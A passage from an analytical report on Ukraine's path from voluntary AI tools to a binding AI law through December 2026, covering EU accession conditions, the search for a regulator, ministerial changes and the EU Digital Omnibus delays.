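The comparison with 2024 has limits. The strategy was a draft government order, while the white paper had no formal status, so the ministry probably faced stricter reporting rules in 2026. The public also had only about two weeks to comment on the strategy, compared with three months for the white paper. The single reply came from a telecoms association, so it reveals little about what AI companies or digital rights groups thought of the strategy. Still, the report is only three pages long. A similar table for the white paper would have taken little work if there were few comments, and it would have been more useful the more comments there were.

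## From voluntary tools to work on a binding law, to December 2026

### The plan for the second stage

In the white paper, the ministry proposed to start drafting Ukraine's AI law as soon as the EU had adopted its own. The EU signed the AI Act twelve days before the ministry presented the paper, so drafting could have begun almost at once. The ministry wanted the option to postpone some provisions, to give companies more time to prepare and the state more time to set up a regulator.

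A chart of a "possible" timeline in the ministry's English version puts 20 per cent of the EU Act next to 2026 and 50 per cent next to 2027. The ministry does not define these percentages, which could mean the share of the Act that the bill would cover or the share of its duties that would be in force. The chart labels the Ukrainian text a "draft law" in both years, which fits the first reading better, but covering only half the Act would be an odd goal for a ministry that wanted to adopt all of it eventually. Some provisions also matter much more than others, so a law with 20 per cent of the articles could include every ban and almost none of the duties for high-risk systems. The chart stops at 50 per cent and gives no date for full coverage.

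Under the ministry's gradual approach, Ukraine could postpone provisions of the Act but should not adopt conflicting rules in their place.

At the April 2024 meeting, which Moldova also attended, EU officials explained why Ukraine should not wait for accession. The AI Act will apply directly in Ukraine from the day it joins the EU, and they wanted a supervisor with some experience already working by then. Ukraine has since signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but the officials had already said this would not replace transposing the Act. The Ukrainian original describes transposition as practically without alternative, while the English translation says more mildly that the EU "emphasized the need" for it.

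### What the first stage delivered

*Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian legal news site SUD.UA, gives figures from the ministry's June 2026 review. The regulatory sandbox received 90 applications in a year, and 23 experts took part in audits of 15 AI products. The Innovation Development Fund organises the sandbox under the ministry's coordination, according to the International Bar Association. The published figures do not show how many of the 15 products had a medium or high impact on human rights, although the ministry had wanted to admit mainly such products. They also do not show what the experts found or whether any company changed its product as a result.

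Fifteen audits are a modest start for a sandbox that was also supposed to train the state. The sandbox offers no practice in dealing with companies that did not volunteer and may not want to hand over their documents, which a regulator would have to do.

The voluntary code of conduct dates from December 2024. Its signatories promise transparency, fairness, safety and data protection. They also agree to introduce risk management and to report on how they follow the code, which partly answers the monitoring question the ministry had put to readers of the white paper. Fourteen companies had signed by December 2025, equivalent to about 6 per cent of the 243 AI companies in the ministry's study, though some signatories may not be in that count. In June 2026 the ministry reported that 14 companies, including Grammarly, MacPaw, SoftServe and Uklon, had founded an organisation for the ethical use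 of AI. These four are well known, as one would expect with a code that relies on reputation.

Guidelines were the most productive part of the first stage. By December 2025 the ministry and its partners had issued them for developers, universities, schools, civil servants, the media, advertising and intellectual property, according to *White Paper on AI Regulation in Ukraine*, the government's entry in the OECD database. They were preparing others for lawyers, courts and human resources departments. The white paper had also planned guidance for health care and law enforcement, where mistakes can damage people's health or deprive them of their freedom, but the entry doesn't list guidelines for either field as issued or in preparation.

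Three of the planned tools seem never to have appeared: a labelling tool, the legal advisory platform and an agreement with a large AI company. None of them is in the OECD entry or the ministry's figures from June 2026. In March 2026 the International Bar Association still described the first two only as plans in the white paper. The ministry's website still listed labelling as a task for 2023–2026.

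The missing agreements matter most to the public because the trusted flagger scheme was the only first-stage tool that would have started with a complaint from someone who had been harmed.

Meanwhile, the state became a large provider of AI services. The ministry launched an AI assistant on the government services portal Diia in autumn 2025, and more than 350,000 people used it. In May 2026 it added an AI agent to the Diia app. The ministry reports that about three million people used the agent in its first month to get official extracts and pay fines. Most of the ministry's case for delay concerned private companies, but by 2026 a law would also have had to cover the ministry's own products.

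### The accession conditions and the working group

In March 2026 the European Commission gave Ukraine its conditions for all groups of negotiating chapters. One of them is to bring Ukrainian law on AI into line with EU law, as SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026) reports. Taras Kachka, then deputy prime minister for European integration, explained the details to parliament's digital transformation committee on 30 June, according to the committee's transcript. Two benchmarks for the chapter on digital transformation and media apply to AI:

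- Benchmark 10.1 requires Ukraine to align its legislation.
- Benchmark 10.2 requires Ukraine to show that it has the administrative capacity to enforce that legislation.

The second benchmark makes what EU officials had asked for in April 2024 part of the negotiations. Kachka added that EU conditions generally include a track record of results from institutions. A law passed shortly before accession would leave the regulator little time to build one.

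On 1 April, the government had approved a National Programme for adapting Ukrainian law to EU law. It provides for a separate AI law, with a target date of December 2028. Most of the other digital laws Kachka listed have earlier dates, such as the one on digital services, which is due around the end of 2027. He told the committee it would be good if the AI law came sooner.

If parliament takes until December 2028, the law will arrive four and a half years after the white paper, in which the ministry expected the first stage to last two or three years. dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law* reports that the ministry wanted to prepare the bill during 2026, which is compatible with completing the law in 2028. Even on that schedule, the work started late. In the white paper, the ministry had promised to begin after the EU adopted its Act, but the working group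 on the bill first met two years after the adoption, in June 2026.

The group works under the parliamentary committee and has more than 100 members, including members of parliament, officials, civil society organisations, and Ukrainian and foreign experts. At its first meeting, the group discussed why a law is needed, its concept and structure, and how to prepare a regulator. A group of that size can collect objections early, but a few people will probably write the text. The group's link to the committee could make it easier for members of parliament to introduce the bill themselves, without a mandatory public consultation.

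### The search for a regulator

In 2024 the ministry thought Ukraine could not afford a new regulator during the war. By 2026 the government was considering a cheaper option, a single digital regulator. A government representative told the committee in June that the plan was to start with NKEK, the existing telecoms regulator, and have it supervise digital services. AI could follow if the working group and the government agreed. The government was studying the Netherlands and Germany, where large regulators cover several sectors.

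Kachka stressed that the EU does not require a single regulator. EU laws repeatedly call for an independent authority, but in his view one body can fill several of these roles as long as they do not conflict. Opposition member Volodymyr Ariev wanted parliament to create the joint regulator first and write the other laws around it. He feared that Ukraine would otherwise set up several authorities and then struggle to merge them, because bureaucracies tend to grow even when someone tries to cut them.

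Extending NKEK's remit to AI would resemble the British approach of strengthening existing regulators. It would save the cost of a new headquarters and management, but a telecoms regulator has no particular experience with hiring software or credit scoring, so the shortage of specialists would remain. The committee was also still discussing NKEK's independence, which EU law requires for telecoms. Independence would matter just as much for AI, because the regulator might have to investigate a service built by the Ministry of Digital Transformation.

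### The strategy and the change of minister

In June 2026, the ministry consulted on a draft AI strategy until 2030, which was meant to give the country a common plan for developing and using AI. The ministry wants Ukraine to be among the top three countries in the use of AI in the public sector by 2030. The government had not approved the strategy by 20 August, when the new minister, Oksana Ferchuk, told the parliamentary committee that her ministry was still developing it.

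Parliament chose Ferchuk in July 2026, after the ministry had gone half a year without a permanent minister. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had led the ministry since its creation, became defence minister in January. His deputy Oleksandr Bornyakov served as acting minister but did not get enough votes in parliament for a permanent appointment. Ferchuk had spent most of her career in telecoms and logistics companies before becoming deputy defence minister for digital transformation. The new government under Prime Minister Serhii Koretskyi was complete in August, according to *Формування Кабінету Міністрів завершено* (2026), a report in the government newspaper Uriadovyi Kurier.

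In *Кінець епохи Мінцифри?*, an article for the business newspaper Ekonomichna Pravda, Ihor Pylypiv (2026) argues that the ministry's influence depended heavily on Fedorov's political weight and direct access to the president, and asks whether it can keep its pace without them. An AI law would be a good test, since it needs votes in parliament and the cooperation of ministries that use AI themselves.

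AI regulation was not among the five priorities Ferchuk presented to the committee. Her goal for AI was to expand public services that use it, and she wanted to measure success by Ukraine's place in international rankings of AI readiness at the end of 2027. She had not necessarily dropped the law. Her team includes a deputy minister for European integration, and the ministry was testing an AI tool that compares Ukrainian legislation with EU law and produces a table for a specialist to check. But a minister judged by the spread of AI services has less reason to hurry with rules that may slow some of them.

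Searches up to early December 2026 found no AI bill registered in parliament, no approved strategy and no decision on which body would supervise AI.

### Two other drafts

*Проєкт Закону України «Про штучний інтелект»* (2026), which looks like a complete bill, appeared online in May 2026, a month before the working group's first meeting. It was posted under the name Bernaziuk on constitutionalist.com.ua, which is not a government site. Like the EU AI Act, it covers both AI systems and general-purpose models, and combines protection of health, safety and fundamental rights with support for innovation. There is no sign that the government, the ministry or the parliamentary committee adopted it as a basis for their work, so it is best treated as a private proposal rather than a preview of the official bill.

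The health ministry's plan has more official weight, though it too is only a proposal. In November 2026 the ministry proposed risk-based requirements for medical AI and a ban on systems that pose an unacceptable risk, as the legal news service Yurliha reports in *Використання ШІ в медицині планують врегулювати на законодавчому рівні* (2026). The plan could protect patients before the general law exists, in a field for which the first stage had produced no guidelines.

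It could also create coordination problems. Under the white paper's approach, other branches of law should settle questions in which AI plays a secondary part, such as who owns a work that AI has created. But risk levels and bans are central to the EU AI Act. If the health ministry defines them differently from the working group, the maker of a diagnostic program may have to classify it twice, and parliament may have to amend the medical rules soon after passing them.

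### The Digital Omnibus

While Ukraine was preparing to copy the AI Act, the EU changed it through the Digital Omnibus, its package to simplify digital rules. The European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late and many national authorities were not ready. The EU signed the change in early July 2026, according to *ШІ у вашому продукті* by the technology lawyer Vladyslav Kaprytsia (2026).

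The EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, will now apply from December 2027. The rules for AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a lift, will apply from August 2028. The duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine took effect as scheduled on 2 August 2026. The table compares these dates with Ukraine's target of December 2028.

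| Part of the EU AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus | Time from then to December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans, such as the one on social scoring | February 2025 | unchanged | 3 years 10 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | unchanged | 3 years 4 months |
| Telling users that they are dealing with a chatbot | August 2026 | unchanged | 2 years 4 months |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 | 1 year |
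| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 4 months |

The EU's delay brings the two timetables much closer for the most expensive duties. Under the original dates, a Ukrainian law of December 2028 would have come more than two years after the EU's rules on hiring software, but now it would come one year after them. The gap could widen again if Ukraine postpones parts of its own law, as the white paper allows.

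The delay also means Ukraine can learn less from the EU, because the working group is designing Ukraine's high-risk rules before any EU authority has enforced the EU's. The EU has some experience with its bans and its rules for general-purpose models, so a bill written in 2026 could copy those parts with more confidence and leave room to amend the rest.

For Ukrainian companies with European customers, the EU's dates matter more than Ukraine's. Kaprytsia writes that most Ukrainian service companies only use AI systems, so they have the lightest duties. A company that puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk system, however, takes on the maker's duties. He considers contracts a greater danger than fines, because European clients who must comply with the Act will pass their requirements on to Ukrainian suppliers. This supports the ministry's view that companies need to prepare early,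 but it also means many exporters will have to meet EU standards before Ukraine has a law.

### The dispute over the fit of EU rules

The delay encouraged critics of the Act. Ekonomichna Pravda published *Щось пішло не так* ("Something went wrong") in 2026. At the committee meeting on 30 June, MP Kira Rudyk said that many European countries now considered the Act excessive and a handicap in competition with the United States and China. She wanted a Ukrainian law without the Act's restrictions and asked whether the Commission still expected the same level of regulation from Ukraine.

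Kachka agreed with part of the criticism. He attributed some of Ukraine's digital success to light regulation, whether deliberate or not, and said Ukrainians accepted this more readily than people in the EU did. But he saw the mismatch as Ukraine's problem. He compared joining the EU to reaching the next level of a game, which requires a certain share of the achievements and preferably all of them. He knew of no instruction from the Commission to do less. He also expected the EU's simplification to replace some rules with others, because rules are hard to give up once they exist.

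Viktoriia Podhorna, another committee member, had almost the opposite concern. She argued that a copy of the Act would be out of date by 2028 because AI was changing so fast. She mentioned disinformation and a forecast that 15 per cent of people would lose their jobs within two years, and suggested that Ukraine might need special funds for them. She wanted Ukraine to go further than the EU, or at least change its rules at the same time. The AI Act does not deal with lost jobs, so Ukraine could create a fund for the unemployed without endangering its alignment with the Act.

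Kachka replied that the Act was like a socket. He said that Ukraine could have its own model as long as the plug fitted, and that it should pay most attention to the principles underneath the Act, such as fundamental rights, fair competition and data protection. This leaves Ukraine some freedom in how it designs institutions and procedures, but much less in the duties themselves, because the Act will apply directly on the day Ukraine joins the EU.

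The war strengthens the critics' case against regulation. Ukraine has few specialists who can assess AI systems, and those checking companies' paperwork are unavailable for other work, including defence. Many technologies also have both military and civilian uses, and the EU's defence exemption does not cover the civilian uses. A drone maker that sells a civilian version could face the full set of duties for it.

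Ukraine has already obtained flexibility on such problems in other fields. Under the National Programme, it will align its rules on radio frequencies within two years of the end of martial law, because the army uses the same spectrum. In public procurement, Kachka said, Ukraine and the Commission deliberately left out some EU rules that would have invited abuse in an immature market. The AI law, by contrast, has a fixed target date, and Kachka advised against partial solutions in the digital chapter. Digital legislation is among Ukraine's best-rated areas, and he believed full compliance would let the country close that chapter quickly.

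Another reason to align now is that the state already uses AI to serve millions of people who have no say in accession talks, while the complaints scheme planned for the first stage has not appeared. The burden on companies is a good reason to postpone the high-risk duties, as the EU has done, but not the bans, the duty to disclose a chatbot or the appointment of a supervisor. These would cost most companies little, and the supervisor needs time to build the record that the EU will examine. The EU set no dates for individual provisions, so parliament could pass these measures first and add the high-risk duties later.
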